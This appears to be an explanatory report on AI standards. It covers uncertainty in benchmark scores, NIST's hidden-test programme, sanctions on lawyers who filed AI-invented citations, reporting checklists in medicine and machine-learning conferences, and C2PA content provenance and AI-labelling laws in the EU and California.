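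The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than the physics and biology ones. The question writers had assigned difficulty labels, from undergraduate to expert, but these were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may have been wrong. In either case, a developer should not claim that a model has reached "expert level" just because it answered the questions with that label.

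Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how consistently models answer each question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. A model tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time, but its answers to the same logic question varied more. Asking again would therefore expose more of the mistakes in the logic task than in the table task.

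### Small samples and thresholds

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. A single task for an AI agent, a system that carries out a long job with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars. For such cases, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents hierarchical Bayesian methods and free software from the UK AI Security Institute, designed to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. By the paper's rule of thumb, conventional t-tests need at least 20 to 30 results per group.

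The main idea is partial pooling. In a hacking test with several categories, an AI model might solve about half of the tasks overall but only one of eight in cryptography. Taken alone, the cryptography result suggests a success rate of 12.5%. But eight tasks is a small sample, and the model did much better on related tasks. A hierarchical model pulls the estimate towards the overall average, by an amount that depends on how much the categories differ and how many results each has. If the results from the other categories counted as much as eight more cryptography tasks with a 50% success rate, the estimate would rise to 31%. If the AI model had instead solved ten of 80 cryptography tasks, which is also 12.5%, the same information would raise the estimate only to 16%.

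This also changes what an evaluator can say about a safety threshold, such as those in the company policies that system cards report on. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned when a model gets 25% of a test right. A rule based on the score alone would class 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous, though hardly anyone would think the two differ that much. A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the model's true ability is above the threshold, and the developer could promise to act once that probability reaches, say, 10%.

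A Bayesian analysis takes more work and judgement. The evaluator must choose a prior, which states what results were plausible before the test, and check that the calculation has settled on a stable answer. A developer could choose a prior that makes a reassuring result more likely, so it should publish the prior with the result. For a simple comparison of two models on several hundred questions, pairing their results question by question would usually be enough.

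### How many evaluations report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The figure is approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that were reviewed twice, the reviewers agreed only moderately well across the whole questionnaire. The count also ends before NIST published its guidance, and it covers researchers presenting new tests, not companies releasing models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, points out that a missing error bar does not prove that a difference is noise. Some gaps are large enough to be clear without a calculation, but models at the top of a leaderboard are often only a few points apart, and readers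 need error bars to judge differences that small.

### What error bars leave out

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are a random sample of all similar questions, which is rarely true in practice. In the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. About 12% relied entirely on easily available data, and another 27% relied on it partly.

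The researchers give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large ones. Adding more questions from the same competition would shrink the error bar but would not change the bias.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is worse, because it can make a bad result look precise. A model that has memorised the answers will score high on the benchmark but do less well on new questions. It is also likely to repeat those answers on every try, which lowers W and narrows the interval, so more tries won't reveal the problem.

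Marking errors can also distort scores more than chance does. More than 80% of the benchmarks in Bean's review used exact matching for at least some answers, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong. If the marking software rejects one in 20 of a model's correct answers, a true score of 70% becomes 66.5%. That would reverse a three-point lead over a model that used the expected format. When another AI model does the marking, the international network advises evaluators to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

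The average may be the wrong thing to report for agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study in which researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They measured how consistently an agent behaved, how well it handled rephrased instructions and software faults, how well it could predict its own failures and how much damage those failures did. Agents often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Many handled real faults well, such as a service timing out, but did poorly when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

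Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on 200 tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 140 tasks and fails the other 60, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of completing any task. A business could avoid giving the steady agent the tasks it fails, but it wouldn't know when to check the erratic agent, which would succeed in all five runs of a given task only about 17% of the time. Yet by the formulas above, the erratic agent has the smaller standard error for generalized accuracy, at 1.4 points against 3.2. The standard error measures how precisely the evaluator knows the agent's average accuracy, not how far a user can rely on the agent.

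The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, since the study used few benchmarks, and newer models may do better. They also found that grading errors had distorted their measurements. Some of the official answers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

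The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft lists the number of runs as a setting that evaluators can adjust to balance cost against uncertainty. That seems reasonable for a quiz-style benchmark, where repetition does little to improve estimates of generalized accuracy. But for an agent that can issue refunds or delete files, the researchers have the better argument, because a buyer needs to know how often the agent will act differently when given the same task again.

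### Hidden test data

Evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping the questions secret, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, launched in July 2026. According to NIST's (2026) road map for the programme, data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit a model. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them all with the same metrics, so developers learn how their models did without having the chance to train on the questions. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the institute protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

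NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which give the model text and images and ask for a written answer:

| Test | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

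These are closer to real work than most benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean's review used complete real-world tasks. NIST also promises to publish uncertainty measures next to every score.

The programme is still small. It started with results from a single model, which the website calls "Example Model 1". NIST will accept only a few more models and tests in the current phase, though it hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. Participation is voluntary, unlike some of the pre-release government testing that legislators have proposed. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but doesn't make its questions representative, and NIST warns that, with so few datasets, nobody should expect a model to do equally well on new data or tasks.

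Keeping the dataset hidden also conflicts with the advice in AI 800-2 to share data. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench because they could read the questions and answers. With a hidden dataset, only NIST and the data provider can catch an error in the answer key, and a developer that suspects one has little evidence to work from. Publishing a few sample questions and releasing old tests once they are retired would help, but would require writing new ones.

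Developers also have secrets to protect, and some will not want to give anyone access to an unreleased model. In August 2026, three Google DeepMind researchers announced a trial that uses cryptographically secure computing environments to make private benchmarks of proprietary models easier to trust (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

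## Professional duties and publication checklists

A company can ignore NIST's advice on testing without any penalty. Some other standards that began as voluntary texts are enforced by bodies that control something people need for their careers. A licensing body can stop a lawyer from practising, and a journal or conference can refuse a researcher's paper. These bodies can enforce standards they didn't write.

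### Licensed and unlicensed professions

US lawyers need a licence from the state where they practise, and a lawyer who loses it has to stop practising. Most software engineers, including those who build AI, don't need a licence.

The main computing bodies have codes of ethics. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) point out that these bodies all emphasise a duty to the public but differ in their guidance. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which revised its code in 2018, asks members to avoid harm and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. IEEE puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first in its code, and tells members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. But an engineer expelled by either association can keep the same job, and many engineers never joined either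 one.

The council of US engineering licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it by 2018, when the council announced it would drop the exam. The ACM's council had opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable.

There is also little evidence that reading a code changes what engineers do. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM code and found no effect on their decisions compared with a control group. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody's job or membership was at stake. A code might still help an engineer who already wants to refuse an instruction, and a court could treat it as evidence of how careful engineers behave.

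### Generative AI in legal practice

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association and can't take away anyone's licence, but nearly every state has adopted some version of its model rules of conduct as binding. In July 2024 its ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that explains how those rules apply to generative AI.

| Existing duty | What the opinion asks of a lawyer who uses generative AI |
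|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task requires |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from its users; a standard clause in the contract is not enough |
| Communication | Tell clients about the AI if they ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision |
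| Candour | Check citations and arguments before filing them, and correct any errors already before the court |
| Supervision | Set clear policies for the firm and train its staff |
| Fees | Bill for the time actually spent, and normally not for learning to use the tool |

State regulators reached similar conclusions. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states that issued their own guidance, much of it based on the same rules.

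Courts were using existing rules to punish lawyers for AI-invented citations before professional standards for AI use were settled. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it.

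Penalties have varied widely since. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. In Delaware, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

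Fines and costs orders like these come from courts, which cannot always take away a licence. They can refer a lawyer to the bar, as a Florida appeals court did after finding at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Licensing bodies also deal with AI misuse directly. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports a costs order in favour of the Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers. An expert told the paper that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered a higher amount.

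The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely used count of such cases. His database had 129 cases from 12 countries around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

More people now use AI to write filings, and more opponents know to check for fakes, so this 17-fold rise does not measure how careless lawyers have become. The total also includes people who represented themselves and have no licence to lose. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. Still, three years of well-publicised sanctions have not stopped people from filing hallucinated material.

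Some courts have made the existing duty to check citations explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers who pay for specialist research tools still need to check. The same review cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering, though newer versions may do better.

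Invented citations are unusually easy to detect because the opposing lawyer has good reason to look up each case, and anyone with access to a legal database can show that one doesn't exist. Hardly anyone outside a firm would know that a lawyer had pasted a client's documents into a chatbot or billed three hours for a draft that took 20 minutes. The number of sanctions is therefore evidence about lawyers' candour and competence, but almost none about how well they follow the rest of Opinion 512.

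### Reporting checklists in medicine

Medical journals rely on checklists of what a paper must report. CONSORT, first published in 1996, covers randomised trials. CONSORT-AI, its extension for trials of AI, followed in September 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced the extension, argues that readers can't judge a trial or spot its biases unless the report is complete. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 37 in the general checklist. Researchers have to state, for example, which version of the algorithm they used, what they did with poor-quality input, how the algorithm's output affected clinical decisions and what errors it made.

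*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials and found that the median trial satisfied 90% of all the items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials on generative AI, nearly all involving language models, and found much larger gaps in reporting.

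| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 77% | 36% |
| Human involvement in handling the input | 97% | 34% |
| How researchers obtained and selected the input | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |

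Much of the difference may come from how the reports were marked. Ko and colleagues split each item into questions and gave credit only if a report answered all of them, whereas Martindale and colleagues also counted "not applicable" as a success. The result in the first row is more worrying, because about four in five reports failed that item under either method. A company can change the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so a doctor who reads that "ChatGPT" helped patients needs to know which model the study used.

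The CONSORT-AI checklist is also becoming outdated, because it was written with conventional AI in mind, such as software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy. A colonoscopy image may be too blurred to use, but it's less obvious what counts as poor-quality input when a patient can type anything into a chatbot. Ko and colleagues also note that the checklist has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, or for settings such as how much randomness the model uses.

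TRIPOD+AI covers studies in which researchers build or test a model that predicts something about a patient, such as the risk of needing intensive care. It replaced the original TRIPOD checklist in April 2024 and has 27 main items. Researchers have to describe where their data came from, how they chose the sample size and dealt with missing values, how well the model performs, and what they did about fairness between groups of patients. They also have to say whether others can get the data and code.

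Reporting was poor before TRIPOD+AI came out. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* reviewed 152 studies from 2018 and 2019, and the median study met 38.7% of the original TRIPOD items. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, reviewed 53 studies of models that predict how ill a COVID-19 patient will become. Machine-learning studies met 28.4% of TRIPOD+AI, while studies using conventional statistics met 38.1% of the original TRIPOD. All 53 studies were published before TRIPOD+AI and could not have followed it, so the result is best treated as a baseline.

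Scores from different reviews are hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies on cancer patients, reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%. Its reviewers judged that all 28 specified their model adequately, whereas only 5% of the 152 earlier studies passed on that item. Research may have improved, but a gap that wide probably also reflects differences in how strictly the reviewers marked.

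### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a broader one in 2021. According to NeurIPS (2021), the later version borrowed from datasheets, model cards and the ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, reproduce the 15 questions from 2024. They ask whether the paper:

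- makes claims that match its results, and discusses its limitations
- gives full proofs, or enough detail to repeat the experiments
- provides code and data, error bars and the computing power used
- follows the conference's code of ethics and discusses possible harms to society
- respects licences, and describes safeguards for anything open to misuse
- explains how the researchers paid and protected human participants

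Authors answer each checklist question "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a sentence or two of justification. Under the rules in the NeurIPS template, which appears in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), organisers reject papers without the checklist before review. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, since authors should not be penalised for being open about limitations. That is sensible, because authors would otherwise have a strong reason to lie, but it means that the conference strictly enforces only the presence of the form. Its code of ethics has more force, since the penalties in the NeurIPS handbook (2026) include revoking a paper's publication and informing the researcher's employer.

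Like NeurIPS, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, has authors fill in a checklist, and it provides the best evidence on how they do so. It published the checklists for its accepted 2025 papers, and Jinnath and Zhao analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of them. In the main track, 53% of authors did not say that they had discussed the potential risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. 281 papers, or 15.5%, had contradictory answers, for instance that the authors had created no dataset or other artifact and then that they had documented it.

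Word counts are a crude test, since a short explanation can be good and a paper on grammar may have few risks to discuss. The contradictions are harder to excuse, and a web form could prevent them by hiding the follow-up questions after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

A "yes" on a checklist isn't necessarily reliable either. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because a researcher who made up the results could fill it in just as easily. Software may catch honest omissions. In a trial at NeurIPS 2024, authors ran 234 papers through an assistant built on GPT-4, and over 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. But Goldberg and colleagues, who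 ran the trial, also showed that authors could get better marks from the assistant by using AI to rewrite their justifications, sometimes with invented claims.

### Do mandates improve reporting, or the systems?

No one has yet shown that adherence to CONSORT-AI rose after journals required it. Only two of the 52 journals in the study by Martindale and colleagues did so, and they published just two of the 65 trials. Both trials scored 100%, against a median of 90% for the other 63, but the sample is too small to prove much.

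The 30 trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist had a median score of 92%, compared with 82% for the 35 trials in journals that required no checklist. The first group also scored higher on the AI items (86% compared with 79%), which the general checklist doesn't contain. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to better-resourced journals and more careful authors rather than the requirement.

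Older research on trials of all kinds gives more support to mandates. In 2012 Sally Hopewell and colleagues studied abstracts in five leading medical journals before and after the release of a CONSORT checklist for abstracts. Reporting improved in the two journals whose editors enforced the checklist, but not in the other three, one of which had only recommended it to authors.

In machine learning, a policy softer than a requirement may have been enough to increase code sharing. In 2019 NeurIPS said that it expected code with accepted papers but didn't require it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to about 75%. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy doesn't explain the whole increase.

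These studies, like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measure only disclosure, so none of them shows that better reporting leads to better AI systems. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the NeurIPS programme, said they had no conclusive evidence that it had improved the quality of papers. Accepted papers tended to have more "yes" answers on the checklist, but this may be because good researchers both write better papers and follow the checklist more closely.

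There is a better case that reporting helps others check whether a result holds. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. When the original authors helped, the figure was 85%, and when they didn't reply it was 4%. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, but some attempts probably failed because the papers left out details, a problem a checklist can fix.

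## Recording where content and training data came from

Model cards and checklists are separate from the thing they describe. This works for a model on a company's website, but a picture can pass through several apps and thousands of accounts, and any accompanying document soon gets lost. Provenance standards therefore put the record inside the file. The main one for images, video and audio is Content Credentials, an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It is royalty-free and voluntary.

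### One image, from generator to social network

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a flooded street. The software makes the picture and writes a set of statements about it, called assertions. One records that an AI model created the image, and others can give the tool's name and the time of creation. Another contains a hash, a long number that the software calculates from the rest of the file. Changing a single pixel would produce a different number, so the hash ties the statements to this exact picture.

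The software then gathers the assertions into what C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The claim includes a hash of each assertion. If someone later changed "AI model" to "camera", the assertion would no longer match its hash, and correcting the hash would invalidate the signature. The assertions, claim and signature together are called a manifest, which is usually stored inside the image file.

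A signature is of little use unless people know whose it is. The company behind the generator therefore gets a certificate, of the same type that websites use, from an authority that confirms that the signing key belongs to it. C2PA publishes a trust list of accepted authorities. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), it also has a list for services that confirm the time of signing. Certificates expire, and a trusted time stamp shows that the certificate was still valid when the company used it.

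When someone opens the picture in a viewer that supports the standard, the software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the signer's authority on the trust list.

| What the viewer finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| Everything matches, and the signer is on the list | The file has not changed since a known signer vouched for it |
| Everything matches, but the signer is not on the list | The file has not changed, but anyone could have signed it |
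| A hash or the signature doesn't match | Someone changed the file or the statements after signing |
| No manifest | Nothing is known about the file's history |

Suppose the user now removes a car from the picture in an editor that supports the standard. The editor checks the old manifest and stores it as an "ingredient", with the result of the check. It then adds a statement about the edit, calculates a new hash and signs with its own certificate. A later viewer can trace the picture back to the generator but has to rely on the editor's record of the check. It can't repeat the check because the original usually isn't in the file, as C2PA explains in its guide to the system.

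Finally, the user posts the picture on a social network. The network makes a smaller copy to save space and leaves out the manifest. The picture looks the same, but a viewer no longer finds a record of its history.

### Restoring the link

C2PA's remedy is to combine the manifest with a watermark or fingerprint that survives copying. An invisible watermark alters the pixels slightly, in a pattern that software can still find after compression or light cropping. If the pattern contains an identifier, a platform can use it to look up a copy of the manifest online. A fingerprint is a short summary of how the picture looks, which software calculates without altering the picture. The summary barely changes when someone resizes the picture, so software can search a database for a close match.

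Both methods require somebody to keep the manifest online. They are also probabilistic, whereas a hash either matches or doesn't. A detector that wrongly flagged one genuine photograph in 10,000 would still mislabel 10,000 of every 100 million genuine photographs.

Some watermarks work without a manifest. Google's SynthID is a pattern that Google's own detector recognises as a sign that AI was used. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners.

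*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on which provenance signals survive an upload. In September 2026 the researchers posted AI-made files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded what they could. Most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files made with their own companies' systems. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded files.

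### A valid signature on a false picture

A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA's guide says the cryptography can't assure people that the signed information is accurate, although *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) says it can. A camera that supports the standard can produce a valid credential for a photograph of a fake on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid credential on a picture from another camera.

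The signer is also usually a company whose software or device made the file, not the person using it. According to slides from C2PA (2024), the coalition took human and organisational identity out of the core specification and left it to a separate group. This protects someone who films police violence and doesn't want to be named. However, a newspaper may learn from a credential which camera took a picture but not who held it.

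Missing credentials are harder to interpret. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that people will keep removing the metadata from fakes unless viewers treat its absence as suspicious, which would require nearly all genuine content to have it. In its guide, C2PA answers "maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not want to create a two-tier system. This is fair to photographers with old cameras, but it means that, for now, credentials do more to help honest people prove where a file came from than to expose dishonest ones.

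Research reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels inform users but can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

### Who attaches, keeps and displays credentials

Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added them to some professional models, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches them to every photograph taken with its camera app. Most cameras and phones in use don't support the standard.

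Generator providers have adopted marking faster. In March 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* found that only a minority of providers of image generators used machine-readable marking. In the September 2026 test, 15 of 17 files from ten popular tools had some machine-readable signal, and six of the tools attached a C2PA credential that the researchers could verify. The ten tools are among the best known, so the share of all generators that mark their output is probably lower. Someone who runs an open model themselves can also switch the marking off.

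Many platforms say they look for these signals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. Three audits have tested whether platforms apply labels. The first two came from Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

| Audit | AI files posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
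| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The audits used different files, so the trend is uncertain. But Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% probably isn't due only to the choice of files, because in September it labelled all five files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, companies whose tools the March audit also used. Five files is a small sample, and the researchers posted everything from a single account.

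The September results also suggest that the standard helps. Platforms labeled 28 of 38 uploads (74%) from the six tools with verifiable credentials, compared with eight of 21 (38%) from the other four. But they missed ten uploads with credentials that a free public tool could read. TikTok missed four of these, two months after it joined C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

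Some failures occur when an image is generated. In March, Indicator found that Meta, another member of the steering committee, did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images from its AI website. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explains that Meta AI used an older metadata field instead. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Real feeds are a harder test because people who want to deceive can remove the signals before posting. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning AI-made or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. They counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation,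 so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

A label can also be easy to overlook. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which users have to open.

### Training data with the wrong licence

Content Credentials once included a "do not train" statement that let creators refuse permission for AI training. C2PA removed the statement from the core specification when it removed identity, and the same separate group now handles both. Even if every creator used the statement, it would not affect the text and images that developers have already collected.

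The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, has tried to reconstruct the history of training data. In 2023 Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. They traced each dataset from its hosting site back to the original paper, code repository and sources, and recorded the licences they found. Popular hosting sites had omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong, often more permissive than the creator had intended. By tracing the originals, the researchers cut the share with no known licence to about 30%.

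Many of these errors arise when people combine datasets. Someone might merge 50 collections and put the result online under a single licence, without the original conditions. A start-up looking for data it can use commercially may then choose a dataset whose creators had allowed only academic research. Courts in several countries are still considering the separate question of whether training on such data requires permission at all.

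The group's December 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found the same problem in the sources the datasets were built from. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

Permissions also change over time. In another 2024 study, the group examined C4, a large collection of web pages that developers often use for training. Within about a year, websites had used robots.txt to close off roughly 5% of the text in C4, and more than 28% of that from its most important and actively maintained sources. A record that gives the licence but not the collection date therefore can't show whether a website allowed crawling when its text was collected.

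A datasheet asks about much of this in prose. A provenance record puts it into fields that software can search and that people can carry over when they combine datasets. The Initiative's own records, and the standards that the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published in 2024, cover broadly similar ground:

- the dataset's name, version, identifier and publisher
- the websites, people or earlier datasets that the material came from
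- when, where and how someone collected it, and whether an AI model generated any of it
- the licence, evidence of consent, and any personal or copyrighted material
- the intended uses and any restrictions

Unlike a Content Credential, such a record usually has no signature. A developer could sign it, as some already sign model files, but the signature would show only who wrote the record. An outsider still could not confirm that the company trained its model on that dataset and nothing else.

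### What the EU and California took from voluntary work

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose them, but people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so labelling much of what appears on social media is left to the platforms.

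The Act doesn't specify a technique, but a voluntary code of practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of its technical measures. Signatories must mark images, video and audio with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so passages of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need only a watermark, which subtly influences the model's choice of words. Signatories must also offer a free detector and make it work with other companies' systems by 2 February 2027.

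This is close to C2PA's combination of a signed manifest and a watermark. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. That may be slightly too strong, since *AI Watermarking* describes a less prominent alternative, SEAL, that also protects metadata cryptographically. C2PA is still the obvious choice for a company that wants other firms' software to read its marks.

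By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 that signed the section on marking include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or, more surprisingly, Adobe. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

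California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators moved the date to 2 August, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). They amended the Act again on 30 September with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers every provider of a publicly accessible generator, not only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. It gives the provider, the system and its version, the time, an identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

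The hidden disclosure has to work with "widely recognized industry standards", which gives a voluntary specification legal weight without naming it. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. According to C2PA's own guide, people can remove its metadata, so a provider relying on metadata alone would have trouble meeting that condition, and adding a watermark would help.

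The laws differ most on platforms. The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. In California, AB 2713 will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from 1 January 2027, and will prohibit them from knowingly stripping it when they can avoid it. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), these duties apply only to data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so a platform could ignore a generator's custom format. Camera makers will have to offer a similar hidden disclosure on new devices from 2028, under a 2025 amendment summarised in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*.

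Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 providers that met California's original threshold, and found none for seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

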